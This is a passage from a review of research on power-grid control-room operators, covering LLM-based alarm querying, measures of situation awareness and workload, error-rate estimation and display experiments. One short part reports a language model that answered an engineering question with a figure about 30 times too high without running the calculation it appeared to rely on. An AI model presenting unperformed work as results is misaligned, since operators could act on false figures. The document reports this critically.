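Transmission companies also plan outages, and a rule that suppressed every alarm from an area under maintenance would build the same mistake into the software. EPRI's prototype for AEMO is safer because it uses outage records to flag a link to planned work but leaves the alarm visible, so the operator can still question the explanation.

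Dadashi and colleagues observed existing practice and did not compare two alarm systems. FirstEnergy and OG&E compared message counts but did not measure how operators performed before and after. A better test would be to run the same storm in a simulator with the old and new alarm systems. The nuclear results suggest including a second fault late in the scenario, because that is when crews had the most trouble and when alarm processing sometimes helped.

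### Asking questions about alarms with aLLarMa

EPRI's aLLarMa uses a large language model, the type of machine-learning system behind chatbots, to let operators ask questions about their alarms in ordinary English. Singhvi (2025) presented it in *Control Center of the Future* at an industry workshop in October 2025.

aLLarMa stores alarms and network data in a graph, a database that records how items are connected. An alarm might be linked to a breaker, for example, and the breaker to its substation. If an operator asks which alarms at a substation are chattering, the language model translates the question into a database query. The database runs the query and returns the matching records. The model then puts them into a short answer, with tables or graphics.

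The database step is there because language models can invent plausible facts, an error known as hallucination. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to run engineering calculations for studies of new grid connections. When its developers asked for the maximum load at one point on a standard test grid, the model gave about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The correct limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers now send such questions directly to the calculation instead of the model.

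Singhvi lists hallucination among aLLarMa's difficulties and says that operators need references and a way to verify the answers. Another difficulty is that the alarm text is only partly structured and full of abbreviations that standard models do not recognise. It is also separate from the network model, and a good answer may also require data on protection, weather and outages. Network data differ between companies, so a solution built for one may not work at another. Companies also cannot send confidential network data away to train the most capable models, and the models they can run themselves are more limited.

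An earlier prototype shows how hard the translation step can be. In 2024, EPRI had to use synthetic alarms because AEMO's security rules prohibited using language models on its data. The prototype answered prepared questions correctly, but EPRI warned that answers to freely typed questions would not be accurate.

By March 2026, EPRI (2026) had put a public demonstration online, with long explanations for novices and short ones for experts. It had also added "basic suggested actions", although in 2024 it had considered language models poorly suited to decision making at their level of maturity, because such decisions depend on simulation, forecasting and risk assessment.

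EPRI also said in March that aLLarMa's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but its slides include no measurements to support this. Even if the model never invents an alarm, it can write the wrong query. If it used the wrong substation name, the database might return nothing, and the operator would read that there were no voltage alarms. That would be a false reassurance like the one at FirstEnergy in 2003. An operator could catch the error by checking the query, but would have little time to do so during a flood.

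In *aLLarMa*, Shah, Kelly and Tang have since published a benchmark with its raw test logs. They ran the system on a workstation with a consumer graphics card and on a small 240-watt computer, which a company could keep on its own premises. Keeping the system on site addresses part of the security problem, but they tested the software, not operators using it. According to EPRI Journal, EPRI plans to test systems that combine language models with such graphs, and to work with utilities to measure trust and operational impact as well as accuracy.

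## How is an operator's situation awareness measured?

To find out whether a tool such as aLLarMa helps operators, researchers need to know what the operators understand while using it. They cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from answers, ratings, eye movements or speech. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, covers 38 measurement tools in four groups: self-ratings, observer ratings, questions put to people during a task, and physiological measures such as eye tracking. There is little evidence of how well most of these measurement tools work.

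### What an operator needs to know

A researcher first has to decide what an operator ought to know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) points out that situation awareness means knowing what is critical to the task, not necessarily everything about the situation. An operator could be unaware of most of the thousands of measurements in the control room and still run the grid well.

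In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes goal-directed task analysis, a method for finding the critical information. The analyst lists the goals of a job, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. At the Seattle desk, one goal would be to keep the lines to Renton within their limits, and one decision would be whether to act before another line trips. To decide, the operator needs to know that line 3 is out and how much lines 1 and 2 are carrying (perception), why those flows have risen (comprehension), and how heavily each line would be loaded if the other tripped (projection).

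Endsley, Connors and colleagues applied the method to the power industry after the 2003 blackout. According to *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* (Gooris, Peres and colleagues, 2022), this work produced a goal-directed task analysis of transmission operators' responsibilities, a baseline measurement of their situation awareness and design principles for displays.

The task analysis supplies the test questions, so if it omits something operators need to know, no test built on it will show whether they know it. Gaps are most likely for rare events, because experienced operators can describe what they need for familiar work more easily than for a disturbance none of them has seen.

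### Freezing the simulator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests an operator's knowledge directly. The researcher pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions about the grid. The researcher can then mark each answer right or wrong against the simulator's record of the grid's true state. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear, relevant and easy to mark, and the technique is more sensitive if the questions come at random times instead of all at the end.

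Nuclear researchers have used such questions in control-room tasks. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), the researchers tested perception by asking participants for the approximate range of pressures and temperatures and the state of valves and pumps. They tested comprehension by asking what kind of accident was happening and where the fault was.

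Similar questions would work for a grid. Suppose the simulator freezes just after line 3 between Seattle and Renton trips, with lines 1 and 2 each at 70% of capacity.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | One operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How heavily loaded is line 1, to within 5 percentage points? | 65–75% | 70% | 1 |
| Comprehension | Why has the flow on line 1 just risen? | Line 3 tripped and its power moved to the other lines | Line 3 tripped | 1 |
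| Projection | If line 1 tripped now, how heavily loaded would line 2 be: under 100%, 100–120%, 120–150% or over 150%? | 120–150% | Under 100% | 0 |

The band for the last answer includes both the operator's mental sum (140%) and the RTCA result (134.8%). This operator scores two out of three (67%) but has missed the one fact that calls for action, so the researcher should report each level separately. One freeze also proves little, because someone guessing at the last question would be right a quarter of the time. Over several freezes, the score for each level is the share of questions at that level that the operator answered correctly.

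SAGAT has more evidence behind it than any other measure of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a meta-analysis in which SAGAT detected the differences that researchers expected, such as between experts and novices, in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure was 94% for the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants and separate analysis of each level or question. That implies roughly 80% for the other 88, some of which froze the task only once or twice or combined all the answers into one score. Control-room studies can easily have the same weakness. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), for example, nuclear operators in teams of two or three answered SAGAT questions at only two pauses.

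These percentages probably make SAGAT look somewhat better than it is, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Some of the favourable evidence also comes from SAGAT's inventor, Endsley, who has published a meta-analysis of it.

Freezing the simulation interrupts the operator's train of thought, and a question about line 1 may prompt the operator to check line 1 when the simulation resumes. Varying the questions reduces this prompting. Researchers can also run some trials without freezes to see whether operators act differently.

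A harder problem is that blanking the screen makes it a test of memory. In a real control room the flow on line 1 is displayed on the wall, so an operator has little reason to memorise it. Greitzer and Podmore note that experts group details into meaningful chunks. An expert might remember that Seattle is one loss away from trouble but forget the 70%. A wrong answer to a perception question is therefore weaker evidence of poor awareness than a wrong answer to a projection question.

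### Real-time questions, ratings and eye tracking

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the memory problem by asking questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible. Because the operator can look up the answer, the researcher records response time as well as accuracy. In a grid simulation, an experimenter playing the RC could phone the operator and ask which loss of equipment would cause the worst overload. The call would feel natural to operators, but it would take up some of their attention. A slow answer may also mean that the operator was busy rather than unaware.

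Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten aspects of a situation after a trial. Three concern the demands on attention (D), four concern the attention the person could supply (S) and three concern understanding (U). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

SART score = U − (D − S)

SART mixes situation awareness with workload, which researchers usually want to measure separately. Suppose an operator rates each item from 1 to 7, and the totals on a quiet shift are 15 for understanding, 6 for demand and 16 for supply, which gives a score of 25. If demand rises to 18 during a storm while understanding and supply stay the same, the score falls to 13.

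Self-ratings may also reflect confidence more than knowledge, because people cannot report what they don't realize they have missed. At 15:10 on the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators would probably have rated their understanding highly, but a SAGAT question about which lines were out of service would have exposed their error. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside SAGAT because together they identify operators who are confident but wrong.

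An observer, such as a simulator instructor, can rate the operator instead. The instructor might give credit for opening the RTCA display after line 3 trips and warning the RC about line 1. But an operator may open the right display out of habit, or understand the situation without saying anything. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that researchers consider questioning techniques more valid than observer ratings because questioning is relatively objective.

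Eye tracking records where operators look, for how long and in what order. After line 3 trips, for example, it could show how soon the operator looked at lines 1 and 2. It doesn't interrupt the task, but it doesn't show whether operators understand what they are looking at. An operator can look at a line while thinking about a phone call. Gooris and colleagues note that a long gaze at part of a display may mean that it is important, or that the person is having difficulty extracting information from it.

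Some evidence suggests that gaze is informative about situation awareness. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021), a driving study, cites earlier research in which a measure of whether people looked within half a second of a threshold crossing correlated better with task performance than SAGAT did. Looking in time is most of what a task of detecting such crossings requires, but deciding what to do about an overloaded line requires much more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues undertook a systematic review, *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, because it was unclear which physiological measures could substitute for direct ones.

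### The Texas A&M pilot

Gooris and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried eye tracking on a simulated grid. Their three participants, two young men and a young woman, already knew the simulation. The paper describes the participants as subject matter experts and also as experienced students standing in for operators.

The test grid had 42 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads connect. A simulated tornado disconnected three lines. Participants had to prevent a cascading blackout, keep equipment within its limits and disconnect as little load as possible.

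In a first session, held by video call, each participant completed three rounds of the task while thinking aloud. In a second session, they repeated the task with an eye tracker. The researchers transcribed what participants said and used the transcripts for a cognitive task analysis based on Greitzer and Podmore's decision model. Endsley's goal-directed task analysis starts from the goals of the job, whereas this analysis started from what three people happened to mention.

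The analysis produced 16 objects, 26 actions and 15 mental models, which are beliefs about how the grid or its display works. One mental model was that adjusting generation can reduce the flow on a line. But six were about what symbols mean, such as the one for a transformer, and the actions included figuring out what the buses, charts and logs meant. Working operators would already know this about their own displays, so the list partly describes people learning to use a simulator.

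The main eye-tracking result came from the window for adjusting a generator. Participants fixated about 38 times, for a total of 16.8 seconds, on the area where they entered the desired output, and about 12 times, for 3.6 seconds, on the area that showed the generator's minimum and maximum. They often requested more power than the generator could produce, and then got no additional power.

Gooris and colleagues concluded that the entry area drew attention away from the limits. They suggested making the limits larger or changing their colour, and adding a warning when a request exceeds the maximum. Their conclusion is plausible, but people have to look at a box to type in it, so some of the difference in gaze time would appear with any layout. The impossible requests are better evidence of a problem than the gaze times.

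The researchers then compared the eye-tracking data with the task analysis. Generators were among the things participants mentioned most, and participants also looked at them a lot. This is only a loose match, and both sets of data came from the same three people. The researchers did not calculate a correlation or test what participants knew with a measure such as SAGAT, so the study cannot show that eye tracking measures situation awareness.

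Some of the other findings are also hard to interpret. Participants often failed to see alternative ways of controlling the flow, which the researchers attributed to faulty mental models, but participants were also encouraged to keep using the methods they preferred. The gaze figures are approximate totals with no breakdown by person, and thinking aloud may have changed where people looked. Gooris and colleagues present the work as a pilot for trying out methods. It succeeded as a usability test because it found a fault that a designer could fix.

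### Scoring cues, stories and actions

Greitzer and Podmore also proposed using their decision model to measure situation awareness. An analyst goes through a transcript step by step and compares five things with what should have happened: the cues the operator monitored, the mental models they applied, the actions they considered, the actions they took and the story they developed. The analyst also colours each remark about the state of the grid according to the level of situation awareness it shows, using red for a missed chance to reach comprehension.

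The method was demonstrated on a scenario of reconnecting a grid after a blackout. Industry experts wrote a hypothetical script for the conversations, so the scores don't measure the situation awareness of real operators.

In the script, the West and Central operators want to join two separate parts of the grid, but the voltages on either side of the open breaker differ by more than the permitted 1 kilovolt. A 230-kilovolt line between the two parts is connected only at West's end. Because it carries no load, the line acts as a capacitor and raises West's voltage. At first nobody thinks of this, and Central asks a third operator, East, to support the voltage by raising a generator's reactive output. East does so three times, but Central's voltage stays the same.

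The operators had assumed that East and Central were connected. The unchanged voltage and flow are cues that contradict this assumption, and the analysis records the mismatch. At step 53, the RC suggests that a breaker might be open although the display shows it closed. An inspection confirms that the breaker is open.

At step 79, the West operator remarks that the unloaded line is feeding reactive power into West's substation. Greitzer and Podmore score this as comprehension. At step 82, the Central operator proposes disconnecting the line from West and energising it from Central, which would lower the high voltage and raise the low one. The other operators quickly agree. Greitzer and Podmore score the proposal as projection.

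Greitzer and Podmore score situation awareness less consistently than their claim that they could track it "with such high precision" suggests. They put West, Central and the RC at the level of perception until step 79, yet the RC's deduction at step 53 is comprehension by Endsley's definition. East's prediction at step 25 that raising the generator's output will raise Central's voltage is projection, but it is wrong. A score needs to refer to a particular question and show whether the operator was right, as SAGAT scores do.

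The method also depends on the analyst's judgement of what the operator should have noticed, and here the analysts knew the solution. In a fairer test, several people would independently score recordings of real operators and compare their results. Still, the method needs no freeze or eye tracker, and analysts can use it to identify the idea an operator was missing. SAGAT could show that the Central operator did not understand the voltage difference, but a trainer would learn more from knowing that nobody had thought of the line as a capacitor. *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators* (Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues, 2010) therefore recommends the approach for managing simulator training.

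### How poor awareness arises on a grid

Panteli and Kirschen (2015), in *Situation awareness in power systems*, attribute poor awareness largely to the growing size and complexity of grids, which make it hard for operators to form a complete and accurate picture of their own area. *Assessing the impact of insufficient situation awareness* describes how poor awareness leads to a delayed, incorrect or deficient response to an incident.

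In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed without the operators knowing, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. If they had known of the failure, they could have checked their other displays.

*Assessing the impact of insufficient situation awareness* uses a Markov model to estimate how operators' awareness and the condition of the information systems affect the probability of a blackout. In a Markov model, a system moves between a set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the present state. In a simple version, one state might be "alarms working, operator aware" and another "alarms failed, operator unaware". A line trip would be more likely to lead to a blackout from the second state because the operator would respond late.

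The paper illustrates the model on a standard 24-bus test grid. Such a model can show that a software failure is more dangerous when nobody notices it, but its results depend on how often operators lose awareness and how quickly they regain it. Estimating those rates would require measurements from many operators in many disturbances, which a pilot with three participants cannot provide.

### Can situation awareness explain an error?

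NERC's industry guideline *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017) adopts Endsley's three levels. Panteli and Kirschen note that inadequate situation awareness contributed to several large disturbances worldwide. Critics doubt that attributing an operator's error to lost situation awareness explains much, because the explanation is circular if the error is the only evidence of the loss.

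Greitzer and Podmore's warning about hindsight applies here too, since a reviewer who knows the outcome may see a failure to notice something where there was none. Greitzer, Schur and colleagues (2008), in *A Sensemaking Perspective on Situation Awareness in Power Grid Operations*, likewise recommend asking why operators saw the situation as they did. At FirstEnergy, the alarm list showed no new alarms, which would have made the neighbouring utility's phone call easier to doubt.

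Another criticism concerns whose awareness to measure. *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems*, a study of energy distribution in the UK, argues for studying the coordinated behaviour of the whole system instead of one individual.

Researchers can best answer the charge of circularity by measuring awareness separately from the error, preferably before it happens. With SAGAT, they can do this in a simulator and test whether operators with low scores go on to make worse decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. If the scores merely reflected performance, the association should be much stronger. We would expect a moderate one if awareness helps but operators sometimes choose badly despite understanding a problem, or succeed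 by luck when they misunderstand it. The association does not prove that awareness causes good performance, because experience could improve both.

This reply works for experiments, but accident investigators arrive after the event and cannot freeze it to question operators. They need other evidence of what operators believed before the outcome was known. The 2003 inquiry had such evidence because FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the neighbour's report more than half an hour before the company's own lines began to trip.

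## What makes the work mentally demanding, and how is that measured?

Researchers measure workload separately from situation awareness, but they face a similar difficulty, because they cannot observe mental effort directly either.

The simplest way to raise workload is to add tasks. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) created underload, normal load and overload conditions by changing how often new tasks began. Participants managed a set of pumps while listening for radio requests from air-traffic control. No pumps failed in the underload condition, while at least two failed per minute in the overload condition.

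One task can also be demanding by itself. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) used a memory test in which a blue square moves around a grid of nine and participants recall where it was a certain number of steps earlier. Going from one step to three makes them hold more in mind without adding a new task. Interruptions have a similar effect in a control room, since an operator whose phone rings halfway through a switching order has to remember the next step. Uncertainty adds to the load too. Svensson (2025) points out in *Being in Control* that when generation suddenly drops, operators have to work out whether equipment has failed or the weather has changed. Time pressure makes all of this harder.

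These demands need different remedies. A second operator can take half the phone calls but cannot make a wind forecast more certain, and the two operators then have to keep each other informed. EPRI warned Transgrid that extra staff help only up to a point, because dividing the work too finely may reduce situation awareness and slow analysis.

### Why quiet periods are a problem

People who watch for rare signals tend to become slower or less accurate over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, attribute this to the gradual depletion of a limited mental resource. They cite experiments in which people missed more signals when these were faint or when they had a second task, and did better when a warning came first.

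On this account, a quiet shift is demanding because the operator has little to do but must keep watching displays on which almost nothing happens. A rival explanation is that attention wanders because the task is too dull to hold it. Either way, an operator may be late to notice a voltage that drifts over an hour without setting off an alarm. If a line then trips, the operator suddenly has too much to do and an out-of-date picture of the grid.

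The evidence for this in grid control rooms is mostly indirect. Laboratory vigilance tasks are simpler than running a grid, and their participants can't get up and talk to a colleague. Svensson found that many experts in Nordic transmission, hydropower and nuclear control rooms worried about operators becoming passive observers, but these were expectations about future automation, and nobody had measured how much operators missed.

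### What the measures record

| Measure | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | A person's own ratings of six aspects of a task | Memory, confidence and how the person uses the scale |
| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under load | Anxiety, movement, breathing and caffeine |
| Pupil size | Widening of the pupil during mental effort | Light from the room and screens, and emotion |
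| Gaze | Where the eyes move and how long they stay | Screen layout, experience and the type of task |
| Secondary task | Capacity left over from the main task | The priority a person gives it, and whether both tasks need the same senses |

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate mental demand (MD), physical demand (PD), time pressure or "temporal demand" (TD), effort (E), their own performance (P) and frustration (F). *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), which used the questionnaire with nuclear operators in simulated scenarios, gives an unweighted formula for ratings from 0 to 100:

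Workload = [MD + PD + TD + E + (100 − P) + F] ÷ 6

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) can be scored as a simple average of six ratings, though some versions give more weight to the aspects that matter most in a particular job. The average can hide what an operator most needs help with. Suppose an operator in a storm rates mental demand at 85, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 90, effort at 80, performance at 70 and frustration at 45. The average is 63, which looks moderate although the operator is very short of time. Physical demand pulls it down because the operator works at a desk. Researchers should therefore publish the six ratings as well as the average.

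Physiological measures do not depend on memory or honesty, but they are less specific. Idaho National Laboratory's measures for nuclear control rooms include percentage change in pupil size, but pupils would also change size when an operator glances from a dark screen to a bright one. Gaze is also ambiguous, because rapid scanning may mean that an operator is overloaded or is checking the displays thoroughly. In Sturman and colleagues' study, distribution operators with more years in the job looked at more points per minute, but over a narrower area.

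Researchers use a secondary task to test how much capacity the main job leaves free. Sturman and colleagues describe an earlier rail-control simulation in which an added task harmed the performance of people who were poor at using cues but had no effect on those who were good at it. The method suits simulators better than live control rooms, where it would take attention away from the grid. The choice of task also matters. A phone call competes more with reading a procedure than with looking at a diagram, because the call and the procedure both use words.

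Measures of workload often disagree. Sturman and colleagues monitored 38 operators from four Australian distribution control rooms during two 20-minute periods of ordinary work. A forehead sensor measured oxygen in the front of the brain, which tends to rise with mental effort, and the operators rated their workload on a version of the NASA-TLX. Oxygen levels correlated with ratings of effort in both periods, but with ratings of time pressure in only one period and of mental demand only in the other. These correlations were between 0.32 and 0.38, so the two measures shared only about 10% to 14% of their variation.

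Operators who did better on a separate test of recognising and using cues had smaller rises in brain oxygen (about 1%, compared with 2.2% for the others). The two groups did not differ significantly in their workload ratings or their years as controllers. One explanation is that two people can find a shift equally busy while one of them works harder to keep up. But the researchers did not measure how well anyone did the job, so it is not known whether operators with larger rises made more mistakes.

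### The Australian market operator's seven screens

Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, studied three operators over four days at AEMO's Brisbane control room. AEMO funded the study. The operators had less than a year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience. The two less experienced operators took part in simulated emergencies in a replica of the control room. The newest and the most experienced were then recorded at work during two morning handovers and two uneventful afternoons.

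The operators wore electrodes on their wrists, and one operator in each session wore eye-tracking glasses. The operators also completed the Workload Profile, rating from 0 to 100 how much attention a task required in eight areas, such as visual processing, listening and speech. The table gives the averages, with arrows where an operator rated successive phases of an exercise.

| Session | Newest operator | More experienced colleague |
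|---|---|---|
| Two states' grids separate, part 1 | 7 → 84 → 50 | 28 → 55, then stable |
| Two states' grids separate, part 2 | 56 → 39 | 69 throughout |
| Cyberattack | 71 → 15 | 59 → 81 |
| Tasmanian bushfire, part 1 | 10 → 53 → 45 → 10 → 90 | 31 → 80, then 100 when a line failed |
| Tasmanian bushfire, part 2 | 90, then 50 at the end | 100 throughout |
| Two live handovers | 90 and 50 | 83 and 84 |
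| Two live afternoons | 80 and 80 | 69 and 65 |

Unexpected events usually raised the ratings, but the operator's role also affected them. After the team discovered the cyberattack, the colleague dealt with it and the newest operator had less to do. In the second part of the bushfire exercise, the colleague wrote that the workload was too high to complete all the required tasks. The newest operator rated two ordinary afternoons at 80, higher than most phases of the emergencies, so comparing ratings between sessions would be risky.

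The heart data and the ratings sometimes moved in opposite directions. During the cyberattack, the colleague's rating rose while the heart data suggested slightly less stress. In the bushfire exercise, the newest operator's rating fell to 10 while the heart data suggested more stress. Afzal and colleagues think this operator was mostly watching by then. Watching a situation get worse takes little work but can still be stressful, so both measures may have been right.

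The heart data may also be mislabelled. The published values run from 0.59 to 0.89 without a unit. If they are in seconds, they are far too large for the variability measure the paper names, which is usually a few hundredths of a second in a resting adult. They would fit the average time between heartbeats, since 0.69 seconds corresponds to 87 beats a minute. If this inference is correct, the study tracked heart rate, not its variability. Heart rate also responds to stress, so the direction of the changes could still be informative.

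The eye-tracking results are more useful for design. On the ordinary afternoons, the most experienced operator spent about half the time looking at the electricity market screen. In the emergencies, the 15-year operator had to look back and forth between distant screens on a workstation about three metres wide. During the bushfire exercise, this operator spent about 40% of one phase on a screen showing a written procedure, and kept leaving it to find information or carry out a step elsewhere. Splitting the grid in two required up to five applications.

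Operators had arranged their screens for normal work, in a way that suited emergencies less well. Afzal and colleagues propose saved layouts for different tasks that place applications used together side by side. Some applications could be combined, such as the network diagram and the weather map, and an alarm could display an icon at the right place on the diagram. Operators had to search for procedures among hundreds of Word documents, so the researchers suggest a shared interactive version that would show both control rooms who had done what. They also recommend redesigning applications that are slow and have small text, and testing the alarm sounds, which AEMO had added more or less at random over the years.

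These are sensible proposals, but the study did not test them. The emergencies increased both the workload and the movement between screens, so the data cannot show how much of the load came from the layout. A fairer test would repeat the same emergency with the old and new layouts. Three people are also too few to separate the effects of experience from those of role or personality. (The paper counts 16 recordings, although its own timetable gives 18.)

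AEMO's operators do a different job from those at a transmission desk. Each one looks after the grid of a state or two, and their work includes the electricity market and the equations that keep it within the grid's limits. Their job combines much of what North American rules assign to an RC and a balancing authority. Operators at a transmission company such as Transgrid control the equipment itself and spend more of their time on switching orders and field crews. The time AEMO's operators spend on the market screen is therefore a poor guide to the work at a transmission desk. Distant screens and separate procedures probably cause trouble there too, because transmission operators also move between alarms, diagrams, RTCA results and written instructions.

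### Ordinary shifts and the growth of renewables

A German study of ordinary shifts, *Multifactorial Measurement of Mental Strain for Developing Adaptive Assistance Systems* (Rey-Becerra, Hartwig and Wischniewski, 2025), also used the Workload Profile. It studied 20 dispatchers at an energy supply company, 19 of them from the electricity division, and collected 23 usable sets of questionnaires, 18 from early shifts and five from late ones. Average ratings ranged from 36 for spatial processing to 63 for verbal processing. Standard deviations were above 30, so ratings for a single shift could be far from these moderate averages.

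There were no critical incidents, and the dispatchers felt about as alert after their shifts as before. The study therefore does not support the fear that quiet shifts leave operators drowsy, but people can feel alert and still miss a slow change on a display. Rey-Becerra and colleagues suggest that more variety or responsibility could make the job more engaging. That would be a reasonable response to underload, although extra duties would have to be easy to drop when a line trips.

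Renewable power may be making such shifts less common for some operators. Svensson interviewed 18 experts and received questionnaires from 15 people who worked in Nordic transmission control rooms. Nordic grid companies are shortening the electricity trading period from an hour to 15 minutes, partly to cope with changeable wind and solar output. A 12-hour shift then contains 48 trading periods instead of 12. One engineer who balances supply and demand said that the work required more monitoring and had become more stressful, and that operators could not repeat their present manual tasks every 15 minutes.

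The change did not affect everyone equally. The engineers who switch lines and equipment reported no change in their tasks, and some of their colleagues found it easier to monitor the grid's limits because their tools had improved. The sample is small and the number of people who received the questionnaire is unknown, but the contrast suggests that "operator workload" should not be discussed as if all operators did the same job.

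At Transgrid, the pressure comes partly from the grid running closer to its limits. EPRI reports that the number of five-minute periods when the loss of one element would have broken a limit has risen markedly since 2019. Operators have 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid secure again, and EPRI expects the necessary studies to take longer as more equipment connects. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster likewise describe narrower safety margins and growing demands for information in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*. Both accounts give good reasons to expect more work under greater time pressure, but neither measures workload over time.

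There is even less evidence on large loads. EPRI lists likely data-centre growth among the pressures on Transgrid. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, scheduled a workshop on large loads for its August 2026 meeting (Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026, *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*). Repeated measurements at the same desks, before and after large loads connect, would show whether these loads make the operators' work harder.

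### Estimating the chance of an error

Engineers in the nuclear industry use human reliability analysis to estimate how often a busy operator will make a mistake, which a workload score does not indicate. In *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain*, a 2019 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Adams and Murchison proposed using this method for the grid. They knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They had local distribution control rooms in mind, but transmission operators also carry out switching.

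The analyst breaks a job into steps, identifies what could go wrong at each one and assigns it a basic error rate. The analyst then adjusts the rate for conditions that make errors more or less likely. One common method, SPAR-H, uses eight: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. In a simple version:

Error probability = basic rate × adjustment for each condition

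As an invented example, suppose operators select the wrong breaker once in 1,000 attempts. If time pressure makes this five times as likely and an unfamiliar display doubles it, the probability becomes 0.001 × 5 × 2 = 0.01, or once in 100. Multiplying assumes that the conditions act independently. But a shortage of time also causes stress, so an analyst who multiplies by both may count the same problem twice. Boredom is not among the eight conditions, so an analyst using the method might miss the risks of a quiet shift.

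Adams and Murchison distinguish planned switching, in which operators follow a procedure, from unplanned switching after a fault. With planned work, an operator may choose the wrong path or carry out a step incorrectly. After a fault, the operator may also misdiagnose the cause or choose a poor strategy. The researchers therefore favoured IDHEAS, a method that uses decision trees to map where an operator could go wrong and which conditions matter at each point.

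The researchers did not calculate any probabilities. Their earlier studies at Vermont utilities had outlined the tasks in general terms, but they still needed to know exactly which decisions operators make, how one decision affects the next and how far written procedures help. They also needed to choose a method and renew their contacts with grid companies. Even then, error rates from nuclear plants might not apply to a grid, for the same reason that refinery alarm limits may not.

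Simulator exercises could supply better figures, because instructors can count errors without putting customers at risk. A US project led by West Virginia University, the University of California, Berkeley and Vanderbilt University planned related work. *Augmenting and Advancing Cognitive Performance of Control Room Operators*, a poster by Srivastava, Basumallik and colleagues, describes testing working memory and mental flexibility before and after training, along with eye tracking and skin conductance. The team intended to study students first and then operators. The project was due to run from October 2018 to September 2023, according to von Meier (2019), writing under the same title. The poster contains no results.

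## Do better displays improve operators' decisions?

Long alarm lists and distant screens are partly problems of presentation, so a better display is an obvious remedy. The simplest format is a table, which gives exact values but leaves the operator to work out where each place is and what it connects to. A one-line diagram shows the network schematically, with readings beside the equipment. A voltage contour adds colour to the diagram, like a temperature map in a weather forecast. Software estimates the voltage between measured points and shades the areas where it is low.

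Similarly, a contingency map draws the overloads that a particular loss would cause, whereas the usual RTCA display lists them. Other displays use phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current at least 30 times a second and stamp each reading with satellite time. They can show fast oscillations that SCADA's slower readings miss. The time stamps also let software compare the voltage's phase angle (its position in the alternating cycle) at distant places. A growing difference in phase angle between two places is a sign of stress on the grid between them. An overview screen, often on the control-room wall, summarises the whole system and helps operators decide where to look next.

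### Colour contours at the University of Illinois

Thomas Overbye, an electrical engineer, and Douglas Wiegmann, an aviation psychologist, tested several of these formats on students. In the first experiment, described in *Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations* (2001), they and their colleagues gave 30 engineering students a simulated 30-bus grid. One group saw a table, another a one-line diagram with numbers, and the third the same diagram with contours added. After each loss of equipment, the students clicked on every bus whose voltage had fallen below 95% of normal, then switched in a capacitor to raise the voltage.

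The table group acknowledged the low voltages fastest, by less than a second, but took more than twice as long as the others to correct them. These students also switched in more capacitors than they needed. They had a paper copy of the diagram, but had to match it with the table to find the nearest capacitor. Contours brought no clear benefit over the plain diagram, perhaps because numbers are easy enough to scan on a grid this small. (The published statistics imply that the analysis covered 24 students, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other six.)

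The researchers then moved to a larger grid, a standard 118-bus test network with 13 capacitors. *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations* (Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment with 43 students from power-systems classes. On average, the students were 21 and had taken one or two such classes, according to the conference version of the paper, *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Visualizations* (Wiegmann, Rich and colleagues). The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to see voltages as numbers, 14 as contours and 14 as both. After four practice trials, each student worked through the same 26 equipment losses, which pushed between one and 13 voltages below 96% of normal. The student had to click on the lowest voltage, then use capacitors to restore all the low voltages.

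| | Numbers only | Contours only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the worst voltage, fewer than five low | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Finding the worst voltage, more than eight low | Slowest, with the most wrong clicks | Fastest | In between |
| Correcting the voltages | Fastest, with the fewest capacitors | Slower | Slower |

Contours helped most when many voltages were low at once. Students in the contour group found the worst one in less than half the time the numbers group needed, and made fewer mistakes. Overbye and colleagues compare this with an event on the Delmarva Peninsula in July 1999, when the loss of one generator set off about 85 low-voltage alarms within two minutes. The operators had to cut off customers immediately to avoid a possible voltage collapse.

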